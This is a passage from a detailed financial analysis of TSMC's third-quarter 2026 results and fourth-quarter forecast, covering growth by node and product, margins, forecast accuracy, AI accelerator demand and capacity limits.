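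TSMC probably earned a little more from N5 than before, even though N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 37% to 28%, because total wafer revenue was much larger. TSMC was also converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers, according to LSEG's transcript of the July call. N5's slow growth is therefore a poor measure of demand for N5 wafers.

N3 overtook N5 in the third quarter as the largest source of wafer revenue. Together, N3 and N2 supplied about 85% of the year's growth in wafer revenue, on the same assumption as in the table. N2's contribution had roughly tripled since the second quarter but was still small, at 8% of wafer revenue. That is less than $3.7 billion, which would be 8% of total revenue, including non-wafer sales.

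These shares don't show how much of the growth came from AI. TSMC doesn't publish the customers or products behind each node, and Wei said on the October call that both smartphones and HPC were driving demand for N2.

### How much of the growth came from HPC

High-performance computing made up 68% of revenue and smartphones 21%, 张 reports. A year earlier, the shares were 57% and 30%, according to TSMC's quarterly management report.

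| Product | Q3 2025, US$ billion | Q3 2026, US$ billion | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPC | 18.9 | 31.8 | +12.9 |
| Smartphones | 9.9 | 9.8 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 4.3 | 5.1 | +0.8 |
| Total | 33.1 | 46.7 | +13.6 |

HPC accounted for roughly $12.9 billion of the $13.6 billion increase in revenue, or 95%. HPC revenue grew by about 68% in a year, while revenue from everything else grew by about 5%.

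TSMC rounds its revenue shares to whole percentages. A reported 57% could be anything from 56.5% to 57.5%, and half a percentage point of third-quarter 2026 revenue is over $230 million. Allowing for rounding in both years' shares, HPC revenue could have risen by between $12.5 billion and $13.3 billion, or 92% to 98% of the total increase. The small drop in smartphone revenue is well within the rounding error, so we can say only that it was roughly flat.

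HPC covers much more than AI accelerators, which is a bigger problem than rounding. Accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If their share was 18% in the third quarter of that year, they brought in about $6 billion. Their revenue would have had to more than triple in a year to account for the whole $12.9 billion increase in HPC. Growth of 60%, the top of TSMC's long-range forecast for their average growth, would have added only $3.6 billion.

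The $3.6 billion figure is probably too low, because Wei had already said in July that accelerators were growing faster than the January forecast. More than tripling also seems unlikely, because Wei didn't describe anything like so large a jump. On the October call he named two other sources of HPC demand, networking chips and processors for agentic AI. Much of that hardware goes into the same data centres as accelerators. AI therefore probably accounted for most of the $12.9 billion, though accelerators alone probably didn't, and the accounts don't allow a closer estimate.

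Smartphone revenue rose 10% from the second quarter, which fits the autumn launch of new phones. HPC revenue rose 22%, and car chip revenue rose 23% from a small base of 4% of total revenue.

TSMC's sales in digital consumer electronics (DCE), which includes products such as televisions, fell 12% from the second quarter. The category accounts for about 1% of revenue. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the call, wrongly expands DCE as "Data Center Equipment".

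The breakdown by region is consistent with the one by product. Customers based in North America provided 79% of revenue, up from 76% a year earlier, and accounted for about $11.8 billion of the $13.6 billion increase. They include Apple as well as the AI chip designers, so North American revenue is no purer a measure of AI demand than HPC revenue is.

### More wafers, and more revenue from each

Based on figures in TSMC's management report, higher volume and higher revenue per wafer contributed about equally to the company's revenue growth in 2025. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.02 million 12-inch wafers that year, 16.4% more than in 2024. Revenue divided by wafers shipped rose 16.8%, from about $6,980 to about $8,150. The two increases compound to the year's 35.9% growth in dollar revenue.

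Growth in wafer shipments then picked up. TSMC shipped 15.94 million wafers in the 12 months to March 2026, 21.3% more than in the previous 12 months, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026).

In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC shipped 4.085 million wafers, with revenue of about $8,100 per wafer. If shipments grew by the same 21.3% over the following year, they would have reached about 4.96 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue of $46.72 billion would then be about $9,430 per wafer, 16% more than a year earlier. On this rough estimate, slightly more than half of the revenue growth came from volume. The true share could easily differ by several points, but growth from volume alone would have required 41% more wafers, which is hard to believe because TSMC's factories were already almost full in the second quarter.

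Revenue per wafer can rise without a price increase when customers switch to newer nodes, whose wafers cost more. It also includes packaging revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC shipped 3% fewer wafers than in the third, but its revenue in dollars rose 1.9%, while N3 went from 23% to 28% of wafer revenue. The shift to newer nodes continued in 2026, when N3 reached 33% and N2 started to sell, so it probably explains a good part of the 16%.

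Price increases may explain some of the rest. heise online concluded from the January accounts that TSMC's chip prices were rising. On 15 October Wei said that TSMC prices wafers by technology and by where it makes them, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. More output from plants in expensive countries could therefore also raise the average price. TSMC's accounts don't separate these effects.

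A large increase in wafer shipments is better evidence of demand than higher prices alone, because it means that customers took delivery of many more chips. If TSMC had shipped the same number of wafers at higher prices, record revenue would mostly have reflected its power over customers during a shortage.

### N2 and the fall in gross margin

Gross margin fell by 1.3 points in the third quarter of 2026, after rising for four quarters in a row from 58.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 67.7% a year later. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) and TSMC both attributed the fall to larger shipments of N2 chips. As with any new node, much of the cost of N2 came before the output.

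TSMC's July forecast that N2 would take 3 to 4 percentage points off gross margin allows a rough estimate of N2's early margin. The reduction equals N2's share of revenue multiplied by the gap between its margin and the margin on everything else. If N2 brought in 8% of revenue, the gap was about 38 points for a 3-point reduction (3 ÷ 0.08) and 50 points for a 4-point reduction. TSMC's other products would then have had a gross margin of about 70%, and N2 one of between 20% and 32%. These figures are only indicative because they assume that the forecast was exactly right and that N2's share of all revenue was the same as its share of wafer revenue. Even so, N2 was probably selling for more than it cost to produce in its first year of volume sales, though at a much lower margin than the older nodes.

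The margin fell by 1.3 points, less than the 3 to 4 points that TSMC had forecast for N2 alone, so other changes must have added about 2 points. One was the weaker Taiwan dollar, which raises the margin because TSMC earns its revenue largely in US dollars and pays many of its costs in NT$. A 1% move in the exchange rate changes the margin by about 0.4 points, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call a year earlier. The Taiwan dollar lost about 1.2% against the US dollar between the second and third quarters, which would have added 0.4 or 0.5 points.

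The rest presumably came from the offsets TSMC had listed in July, including strong demand, cost cuts and the flexible use of machines across N7, N5 and N3. Overseas plants had the opposite effect, as in earlier quarters.

Currency played a bigger part in the comparison with 2025. By the same rule, the 6.9% difference in exchange rates would account for 2 to 3 points of the year's 6.9-point rise in gross margin. The other 4 points or so are a real improvement, which TSMC achieved while starting up a new node.

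TSMC's inventory figures are consistent with its explanation that a new technology lowered its margin. If orders had weakened, unsold or unfinished wafers would probably have piled up, but inventory fell from 87 days' worth to 82. Wendell Huang attributed the fall to higher wafer shipments. Some of the N2 work that had raised inventory in June had apparently been sold by September. Inventory was still above the 74 days of a year before. The figure excludes any chips that TSMC's customers may have stored.

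TSMC had predicted in April that N2 would begin to lower the margin in the second half and would take 2 to 3 points off it over the full year, according to LSEG (2026). In July it forecast a reduction of 3 to 4 points in the second half, which is about 2 points over the full year. The start-up of N2 was therefore lowering the margin about as much as TSMC had planned, and perhaps slightly less. In the longer run TSMC expects N2 to be more profitable than N3, according to Statementdog's transcript, which would help to raise the margin.

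### Why profit grew more slowly than revenue

Revenue rose 17.6% from the second quarter, but net income rose only 8.0%. The lower margin explains a small part of the difference. Most of it comes from the sale and revaluation of Vanguard shares, which had raised the second-quarter profit by so much. (张 names the company as Winbond, another Taiwanese chipmaker, but TSMC's own statements say Vanguard.)

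The table runs from revenue down to profit. The second-quarter figures for income before tax and for tax come from TSMC's financial statements for that quarter. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published margins and profit.

| NT$ billion | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1,270.4 | 1,494.2 | +17.6% |
| Operating income | 766.6 | about 877 | about +14% |
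| Income from outside operations | 95.8 | 34.6 | −64% |
| Income before tax | 862.4 | about 912 | about +6% |
| Income tax | 155.6 | about 149 | about −5% |
| Net income | 706.6 | 763.1 | +8.0% |

Operating income grew by about 14%, three percentage points less than revenue, because the operating margin was lower. Non-operating income, which is normally mostly interest on TSMC's large cash holdings, fell by NT$61 billion because the second-quarter figure had included the NT$63 billion Vanguard gain. Excluding that gain, it rose slightly.

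TSMC benefited from a lower tax rate, which fell from about 18% of income before tax in the second quarter to about 16% in the third. The rate also fell between the same two quarters of 2025, from 19% to 14%, so the drop looks more like a yearly pattern than a one-off.

Without the NT$2.24 per share from Vanguard, second-quarter earnings would have been NT$25.01 per share. Third-quarter earnings were NT$29.43 per share, 17.7% more than that. Underlying profit therefore grew about as fast as revenue, because the lower tax rate roughly offset the fall in operating margin.

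The comparison with the third quarter of 2025 doesn't have this distortion, because non-operating income in that quarter was NT$24.7 billion, close to the 2026 figure. Operating income rose by about 75%, even faster than net income, because revenue rose by 51% while the cost of making the chips rose by only about 25%. A weaker Taiwan dollar widened the gap between revenue growth and cost growth, but most of the gap would have existed at a constant exchange rate.

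Free cash flow also rose, to NT$476.6 billion from about NT$287 billion in the second quarter and NT$139 billion a year earlier. Operations brought in more cash, and capital spending was lower than in the previous quarter, at $13.8 billion. This could somewhat reassure investors who had worried in July about the cost of expansion, though one quarter's spending depends a good deal on when machines arrive.

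Customers took an average of 28 days to pay, one day less than in the second quarter. Prompt payment is little reassurance about the financing problem Hock Tan had described three days earlier, because TSMC mostly bills chip designers, and the companies struggling to borrow were mostly the designers' customers.

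## The fourth-quarter forecast and the 61% figure

Along with its third-quarter results, TSMC forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for October to December 2026. Even the bottom of that range was $5.6 billion above its record third-quarter revenue. Wendell Huang gave the growth rate at the midpoint, 58%, while some headlines used the rate at the top of the range, 61%.

### Where the 61% comes from

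TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was $33.73 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). Dividing the top of the new range by that figure gives the headline number:

54.3 ÷ 33.73 = 1.610, or growth of 61%

The table does the same for the rest of the range and converts the forecast into Taiwan dollars at TSMC's assumed rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar.

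| Point in the range | Revenue, US$ billion | Growth on the year in US$ | Revenue, NT$ billion | Growth on the year in NT$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | 52.3 | 55% | 1,663 | 59% |
| Midpoint | 53.3 | 58% | 1,695 | 62% |
| Top | 54.3 | 61% | 1,727 | 65% |

The last column uses fourth-quarter 2025 revenue of about NT$1,046 billion, which is the full-year total minus revenue for the first nine months.

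الاقتصادية reported in its first sentence that revenue would grow by "up to" 61%, but omitted "up to" from its headline, which makes the top of the forecast range look like the expected result.

### Comparing 61% with the third quarter's 51%

In US dollars, TSMC's sales grew 41% in the third quarter and would grow 58% in the fourth at the midpoint of the company's forecast, a rise of 17 points in the growth rate. Comparing the 61% with the third quarter's 51% gives a rise of only 10 points, but that comparison mixes the top of the US-dollar forecast with growth measured in Taiwan dollars.

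In Taiwan dollars, growth would rise by only 11 points, from 51% to about 62%. The rise is smaller than in US dollars because of the exchange rate. In the third quarter, each US dollar of sales converted into 6.9% more Taiwan dollars than a year before. At NT$31.8 per US dollar, the gain in the fourth quarter would be only about 2.5%, because the Taiwan dollar had already weakened to about 31.0 by the end of 2025.

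The 17-point rise also reflects current demand less than it seems to, because much of it comes from slow growth a year earlier. TSMC's revenue grew by only $0.6 billion between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. At the midpoint of the forecast, it would grow by $6.6 billion between the same quarters of 2026, almost the same as the $6.5 billion increase between the second and third quarters. Quarter-to-quarter growth would slow slightly, from 16% to 14%.

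Even if TSMC's revenue had stayed at its third-quarter level, fourth-quarter revenue would have been 39% higher than a year earlier. The forecast is better read as another quarter of very fast growth than as a sudden jump in demand.

### The full-year forecast of about 44%

TSMC also raised its forecast for growth in 2026 to about 44% in US dollars, from "slightly above 40%" in July. It was the third increase of the year, as 黃 (2026), in *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*, points out. The new figure follows directly from the fourth-quarter forecast, since the other three quarters were already known:

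35.90 + 40.20 + 46.72 + 53.3 = $176.1 billion

176.1 ÷ 122.4 = 1.439, or growth of 44%

Full-year sales growth would be 43% at the bottom of the fourth-quarter range and 45% at the top, so the annual forecast adds no information to the quarterly one.

The increase since July was worth about $5 billion. Roughly $1.5 billion of it came from third-quarter revenue exceeding the midpoint of TSMC's forecast, and the other $3.5 billion or so came from a higher expectation for the fourth quarter.

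Analysts had expected fourth-quarter revenue of $50.35 billion, according to 张. The midpoint of TSMC's forecast was about 6% higher, and the bottom of its range was 4% higher. Their figure would have meant full-year growth of 41.5%, about what TSMC's July forecast implied. Analysts seem to have stayed close to the company's guidance, even after September sales figures showed that third-quarter revenue had beaten it. The 6% gap therefore mostly reflects how much TSMC's own outlook had risen in three months.

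### The profit margins in the forecast

TSMC expected a gross margin of 65% to 67% and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5%. Unlike the revenue forecast, these ranges depend on the assumed exchange rate.

The midpoint of the gross margin forecast, 66%, was 0.4 points below the third-quarter result. Huang attributed the expected fall to the N2 start-up and the cost of overseas plants, partly offset by higher productivity. The exchange rate probably contributed too, because TSMC assumed a slightly stronger Taiwan dollar than the third-quarter average. By the usual rule, that would take about 0.2 points off the margin.

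The midpoint for operating margin was 1.2 points below the third-quarter result, a larger fall than in gross margin. It leaves 8.5% of revenue for research, sales and administration, compared with 7.8% in the third quarter. Because revenue was also forecast to rise, those costs would have to grow by nearly 25% in three months to reach that share. That allowance looks generous, and TSMC had made a similar one in July that it didn't need.

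Analysts had expected a gross margin of 66.1% and an operating margin of 58%, so only the revenue forecast was better than expected. At the midpoints of the forecast, operating profit would be about NT$975 billion, 11% more than in the third quarter, and revenue would be 13% higher in Taiwan dollars.

TSMC's margin forecasts have tended to be too low. In each of the first three quarters of 2026, operating margin was above the top of its forecast range and gross margin was above the midpoint of its range. But gross margin beat the midpoint by less each quarter (2.2 percentage points in the first, 1.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third), so there is less reason to expect a large surprise in the fourth.

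### How reliable TSMC's revenue forecasts have been

The table compares TSMC's revenue forecasts with its results, in billions of US dollars. The last column shows the growth over the previous quarter implied by the midpoint of each forecast when TSMC issued it.

| Quarter | Forecast range | Midpoint | Result | Result above midpoint | Growth on the quarter at midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
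| Q3 2025 | 31.8–33.0 | 32.4 | 33.10 | 2.2% | +7.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 32.8 | 33.73 | 2.8% | −0.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.2 | 35.90 | 2.0% | +4.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 39.6 | 40.20 | 1.5% | +10.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 45.2 | 46.72 | 3.4% | +12.4% |
| Q4 2026 | 52.3–54.3 | 53.3 | – | – | +14.1% |

Revenue was above the top of the range in four of the five completed quarters and exactly at the top in the other. If the midpoint were TSMC's best guess, as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of five results in a row above it would be 1 in 32. The true chance is somewhat higher, because the same boom lifted all five quarters. Still, the simplest explanation is that TSMC publishes a range it is confident of reaching. A company usually suffers more from missing its forecast than from setting it too low.

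On average, revenue was 2.4% above the midpoint. The same excess in the fourth quarter of 2026 would bring revenue to about $54.6 billion:

53.3 × 1.024 = 54.6

54.6 ÷ 33.73 = 1.618, or growth of 62%

Growth would be 60% with the smallest excess of the five and 63% with the largest. The 61% in the headlines, taken from the top of the range, may therefore be closer to the result than TSMC's own 58%. It is a plausible prediction, though not a correct description of the forecast.

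There are several reasons why the pattern might not repeat. One is that the new range spans $2 billion, while each of the five earlier ranges spanned $1.2 billion. Part of the increase reflects TSMC's growth, since the new range is about as wide as the one for the third quarter of 2025 when measured as a percentage of revenue. But it is clearly wider than the July range even as a percentage, which may mean that TSMC was less sure of the outcome. TSMC may also have moved the top of the range closer to what it really expected.

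The forecast also assumes growth of 14% in one quarter, the largest quarterly increase TSMC had forecast in this period. Much of that growth depends on N2, a new process whose output was still rising quickly. A new process can do better or worse than planned. If the share of usable chips on each wafer improves more slowly than expected, TSMC may have less to sell, even if demand is strong.

Finally, TSMC has little room to add sales late in a quarter when its factories are nearly full. Wafers take months to make, so most of the wafers TSMC would sell by the end of December were already in production when it issued the forecast. This makes a large shortfall unlikely, but it also limits how far strong demand alone can push revenue above the range. To go further, TSMC would need to get more wafers out of its machines than it had planned, as it apparently did in the third quarter.

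TSMC's forecasts are much less accurate over longer periods. Its forecasts one quarter ahead have been off by only about 2%, but in January 2026 it expected revenue of about $159 billion for the year, and by October it expected $176 billion, 11% more. Both forecasts were too low, and TSMC made them while demand for AI chips kept growing faster than it had expected, so these errors are a poor guide to how accurate its forecasts would be in a downturn.

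### AI accelerators to 2029

In January, TSMC forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by an average of 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029, the longest-range AI forecast it has published. On the October call, Citigroup analyst Laura Chen asked how TSMC now saw that growth rate. Wei gave no new number but said it "probably will be higher", according to EconoTimes.

This went slightly further than his answer in July. He probably could not have said anything else, since growth at the January rate would account for less than a third of the past year's increase in high-performance computing revenue.

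Small changes in the average growth rate make a large difference to accelerator revenue by 2029. The table uses 18%, or $22 billion, for the "high-teens" share of 2025 revenue that came from accelerators, and applies a constant growth rate for four years.

| Growth per year from 2025 | Accelerator revenue in 2029 |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | about $127 billion |
| 60% | about $144 billion |
| 65% | about $163 billion |

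These figures are illustrations, because TSMC's average also includes growth in 2025, which may have been above or below that average. But in every row, accelerators would bring in more revenue in 2029 than the whole company did in 2025.

Wei added that TSMC's measure excludes server CPUs. If the spread of AI agents leads data centres to buy more CPUs for each accelerator, TSMC's revenue from AI will grow faster than the rate forecast for accelerators.

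The 2029 forecast is much weaker evidence than the fourth-quarter one. TSMC can count the wafers it will sell in December because they are already in its factories. Customers have not yet ordered most of the chips for 2029, and many of the data centres that would hold them have no financing. We know from Wei's remark that accelerator sales in 2026 were ahead of the January path. Whether they stay ahead for three more years depends on the answers to the questions about capital and returns that Hock Tan raised three days earlier.

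### Caution about 2027

TSMC gave no growth forecast for 2027. Wei said rising component prices and the uncertain economy were still affecting consumer and other price-sensitive markets, so the company was planning carefully for 2027, according to the transcript that 张 published.

He had sounded much the same a year earlier. In October 2025, TSMC's managers named tariffs and price-sensitive consumers as uncertainties for 2026 and said they would plan prudently, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Revenue was then on course to grow by 44%. Their caution about consumers was justified, since smartphone revenue stayed roughly flat, but AI demand grew so much that this had little effect on total revenue.

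A weak phone market would have only a modest effect in 2027 too. Smartphones brought in about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 10% fall would cost TSMC about $1 billion a quarter, or 2% of its revenue, and growth of about 3% in high-performance computing would offset it. Weak PC sales would reduce revenue further.

The AI boom may be part of the reason consumer markets are weak. AI data centres use so much memory that they have helped raise its price for phone and PC makers. If AI spending slowed, memory would probably get cheaper and phone sales might recover. That would make up for only a little of TSMC's lost data-centre sales, given how much those sales have grown.

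The fourth-quarter forecast also sets a high starting point for 2027. If TSMC took in $53.3 billion in every quarter of 2027, its annual revenue would be $213 billion, 21% more than in 2026. The same calculation a year earlier would have given growth of only 10% for 2026. Revenue in 2027 would only match that of 2026 if quarterly sales fell to an average of $44 billion, about 17% below the fourth-quarter midpoint. A poor year for phones alone would cause a much smaller drop.

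## What TSMC said about demand exceeding its capacity

Wei's caution about 2027 concerned phones, PCs and other price-sensitive goods, but he described demand for advanced technologies as extremely strong. TSMC told analysts on 15 October that it had seen no sign of a slowdown, according to 박's report of the call. The company said demand still exceeded supply, even after allowing for limits on electricity and customers' finances.

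TSMC said it still couldn't make enough chips after cutting customers' requests down to what it thought they could power and pay for. That makes its claim of excess demand stronger than a long order book would.

### The outlook for 2027

Reports of the call differ on whether TSMC expected the gap between supply and demand to widen. 박 writes that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 because customers' demand kept growing. In *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 郑 (2026) reports that Wei said the gap was still large. Wei couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their requests.

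Both reports could be right if TSMC expected supply to be tight in 2027 and Wei was talking about a longer period, though neither says this. Wei's answer is safer to rely on because 郑 attributes it to him by name and gives his reasoning, while 박 paraphrases the forecast and attributes it only to the company. Neither report says the shortage will end in 2027.

TSMC's plans are consistent with either version. It expected its annual capacity for N2 chips to more than double in 2027, according to 张's transcript, but the first of its additional N3 factories would not begin volume production until that year.

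TSMC had been describing a shortage for at least a year. In October 2025 its managers said that wafer and packaging capacity was very tight and that they were working to narrow the gap into 2026, according to VectorShift. In June 2026 Wei told reporters "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" and called the year's growth "insane" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). By July he said the gap was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026). TSMC shipped many more wafers over that year, so if its account is right, demand grew even faster than shipments.

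TSMC maintained this position after October. On 23 November, Taiwan's premier met financial and industry leaders to shore up confidence in the economy. Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president who also chairs Taiwan's chip industry association, said there that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth trend, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026). His remark adds little evidence, because an industry representative could hardly have said anything else at such a meeting.

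### How full the factories were

The best outside evidence is Qasim and Tyagi's report of 96.6% utilisation in the second quarter. Huang gave no third-quarter figure in his prepared remarks, but a large drop is unlikely given the accounts.

With utilisation at 96.6%, running every machine all the time would have raised output by only 3.5% (100 ÷ 96.6 = 1.035). Revenue in US dollars rose by 16.2% between the two quarters. At least 12% therefore had to come from new capacity, more wafers per machine or more revenue per wafer:

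1.162 ÷ 1.035 = 1.12

If utilisation had instead fallen to 90%, those sources would have had to add about 25% in three months. That is hard to believe, so the factories were most likely still close to full.

Full factories show that demand was at least as large as supply, but not how much larger, because a factory is full whether it turns away one order or half of them. The only evidence for the size of the gap is what TSMC says and does. Wei said in October that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but the company was building more N3 factories years after that node entered production. This construction supports TSMC's claim that demand exceeded its capacity, because it would not need to pay for new factories just to sound busy.

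Nearly full factories also changed how TSMC could grow. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박. If capacity grew by 8% from the second-quarter level and every machine ran all the time, output could rise by about 12%:

1.08 × 1.035 = 1.118

That is well below the 21% growth in wafer shipments in the year to March 2026, when TSMC still had idle machines to use. It planned to put most of its new capacity into advanced technologies, so the supply of chips that AI companies want should grow faster than average.

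### How TSMC estimates demand

TSMC starts its estimate of demand with its customers' product plans. Advanced chips take so long to design and prepare for production that TSMC knows several years ahead which products a customer intends to make and roughly when. These plans are a better guide to demand than orders for an unspecified number of wafers, because TSMC can compare a planned chip with the customer's earlier products and with rival chips aimed at the same buyers.

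It then talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies. According to LSEG's transcript, Wei said in January that he too was nervous about whether AI demand was real, since a mistake would be a disaster for a company investing so much. He had spent several months questioning the cloud companies, which showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances.

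TSMC combines this information in two estimates, one bottom-up and one top-down, and keeps revising both. A bottom-up estimate adds up the chips each customer expects to sell. A top-down estimate starts from the whole market and works out how many chips it could absorb. TSMC doesn't publish either calculation, but said it considers the cloud companies' capital spending, finances, data centre construction and power supply.

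Some made-up numbers show how one estimate can correct the other. Suppose that accelerator designers together plan to sell 7 million chips in a year. If cloud companies can power 10 gigawatts of new AI data centres, and each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, they can switch on only 5 million:

10,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 5,000,000

A foundry that trusted the designers would build capacity for 2 million more chips than were needed. Wei described this problem in July, when he said that all his customers' truths added together were not a truth.

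As a final check on the cloud companies' answers, TSMC has sent its own teams to look at the construction of US data centres and their power supply. Wei said the feedback so far was good and that the cloud companies were well prepared.

ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites less encouraging reports from June that builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. A site without foundations in June won't run any chips by December. This need not contradict Wei, because the figure is a count of sites, regardless of size, and the largest cloud companies may have been further along than smaller developers. Chips meant for a late site can also go to one that is ready. But if half of the planned sites were late, TSMC had good reason to send people to check on them.

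TSMC's teams could check whether a cloud company would be able to install chips over the next year or two, but not whether it would still want more chips in 2029, when some of TSMC's planned factories would be running.

### Over-ordering and the shortage of 2021 to 2023

In a shortage, customers have an incentive to order more than they need. If a designer wants 100 wafers and expects TSMC to supply only 70% of any order, it can order 143 and hope to receive 100. When supply catches up, it goes back to ordering 100, so its orders fall by 30% even though it needs just as many chips. If the designer has built up a stock, its orders fall further while it uses that up.

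TSMC says it plans for its own estimate of demand, which is smaller than the total its customers ask for. Non-cancellable orders also make it expensive for customers to overstate their needs. Because nearly all accelerators come from TSMC, a chip designer can't easily place the same order with two foundries and cancel one. But two designers can still each plan to supply the same data-centre contract.

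Comparing TSMC's forecasts from the last big chip shortage with its later annual accounts is a useful test of its judgement. The shortage began around the end of 2020, when people working from home bought computers and carmakers ran short of chips. In late 2021, TSMC expected its capacity to stay tight throughout 2022 and any later correction to be milder for TSMC than for others.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
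| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, US$ billion | 56.8 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| Change on the year | +25% | +34% | −9% |
| Wafers shipped, million (12-inch equivalent) | 14.2 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| Gross margin | 51.6% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The forecast for 2022 was largely right, but demand for phones and PCs then weakened and customers used chips they had stored. TSMC's quarterly revenue fell by 22%, from $20.2 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2023. Wafer shipments fell by about a fifth in 2023. Annual revenue fell less because TSMC's average wafer price rose.

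Its customers also misjudged the market. In mid-2022 Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to need, after sales of its gaming chips dropped.

TSMC was slow to see how far its sales would fall. In January 2023, when the decline had already begun, it still forecast slight growth for the year. It was talking then to the same kind of customers it talks to now, and they also had long-term product plans.

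TSMC should find it easier to judge real demand for AI chips than for phone and PC chips. Phones and PCs reach millions of buyers through distributors and shops, and chips can pile up at every stage without a foundry noticing. A few cloud companies buy most AI accelerators, so TSMC can ask them directly what they plan to do. Unused accelerators also lose value quickly as better ones come out, which makes hoarding them a poor way to prepare for a shortage.

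Having so few buyers also makes the market more fragile. If two or three of them cut their budgets in the same quarter, no other group of customers is large enough to take the wafers. A repeat of the last downturn, a fall of 22%, would reduce quarterly revenue from the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast to about $41 billion. That is slightly more than TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so about half a year of growth would be lost. The downturn would hurt profit more, because TSMC would still have to pay for the additional factories.

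*TSMC's record October* (Sean, 2026) points out that makers of chips and servers are paid when the goods ship, while the buyers earn nothing until a data centre has power. TSMC's own sales would therefore give it little warning if data centres were delayed, which is the best argument for sending people to look at the sites.

TSMC is also judging demand for its own product. Wei has reason to sound confident in public, since his confidence can lead customers to order more and investors to pay more for the shares. But the company bears much of the cost if it builds too much, as it did in 2023 when N7 lines stood partly idle. Its private estimate is therefore probably honest, though it could still be wrong. We can only infer that estimate from what TSMC spends.

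Wei's argument about cheap AI models is easier to question. In October he said that wider use of open-source models would make AI more efficient and lower the barriers to using it, which would increase demand for advanced chips. But his prepared remarks included no figures, and TSMC can't settle the question through site visits.

### The steps that limit output

Accelerators need wafers, packaging, memory and powered data centres, so the scarcest of these determines how many can go into service. Extra supply of the others only adds to inventories.

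In January, TSMC's managers said that their own wafers were the main bottleneck for AI. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, they said that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier. The additional N3 factories suggest that wafers were still a bottleneck in October. TSMC also sent teams to check on power, which suggests that it had become less willing to trust what the cloud companies said about electricity.

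Packaging is the other limit inside TSMC. In July the company still didn't have enough packaging capacity, and it welcomed rival packaging companies because their capacity let it sell more wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Asked in October whether TSMC would take over packaging work that a competitor failed to deliver, Wei didn't answer directly but said his priority was to get customers' products to market.

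Each accelerator is also using more packaging. Chipmakers measure large packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC was producing packages of 5 reticles in volume and developing versions of 9 and 14. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so even with no waste at its round edge, it has room for at most 16 packages of 5 reticles or 5 packages of 14.

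| Package size | Area, mm² | Most that fit on one wafer by area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 reticles | 4,290 | 16 |
| 9 reticles | 7,722 | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 | 5 |

Larger packages give buyers more computing power per unit, but TSMC would need more packaging capacity even if customers bought the same number of units. To control the cost, TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

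Equipment limits how fast TSMC can add either kind of capacity. Huang said machine supplies were tight and TSMC was working with its suppliers well in advance. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026), a TSMC executive said at a trade fair in September that the company's estimate of the equipment it needed had nearly doubled within two quarters. The article attributes this to Wei but calls him co-chief operating officer, so someone else may have said it.

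Such a jump can result from a much smaller rise in TSMC's estimate of chip demand. A chipmaker that can make 100 wafers and expects to need 110 has to buy machines for 10 more. If it then raises its estimate to 120, the estimate has grown by 9%, but the equipment order has doubled. If it instead lowers its estimate to 100, it needs no additional machines, which is why equipment makers suffer more than foundries in a downturn. Still, if TSMC's plans can change this much in six months, its long-range estimates are uncertain.

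TSMC has no direct control over several other parts. In her question about over-building, Laura Chen of Citigroup mentioned high-bandwidth memory (stacked beside the processor in an accelerator), the insulating film used in chip substrates, and lasers for data-centre networks. A memory shortage would not immediately reduce TSMC's sales, because designers might keep taking wafers while they waited. If the shortage lasted, they would accumulate dies they couldn't use and eventually order fewer wafers. TSMC's inventory would not include those dies, because the designers would already own them.

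### More wafers from existing plants

TSMC is converting N5 equipment in Taiwan to N3, which is its quickest way to make more N3 wafers. The two generations share many machines, so TSMC can rearrange a line and add what is missing in much less time than the years it takes to build a new factory.

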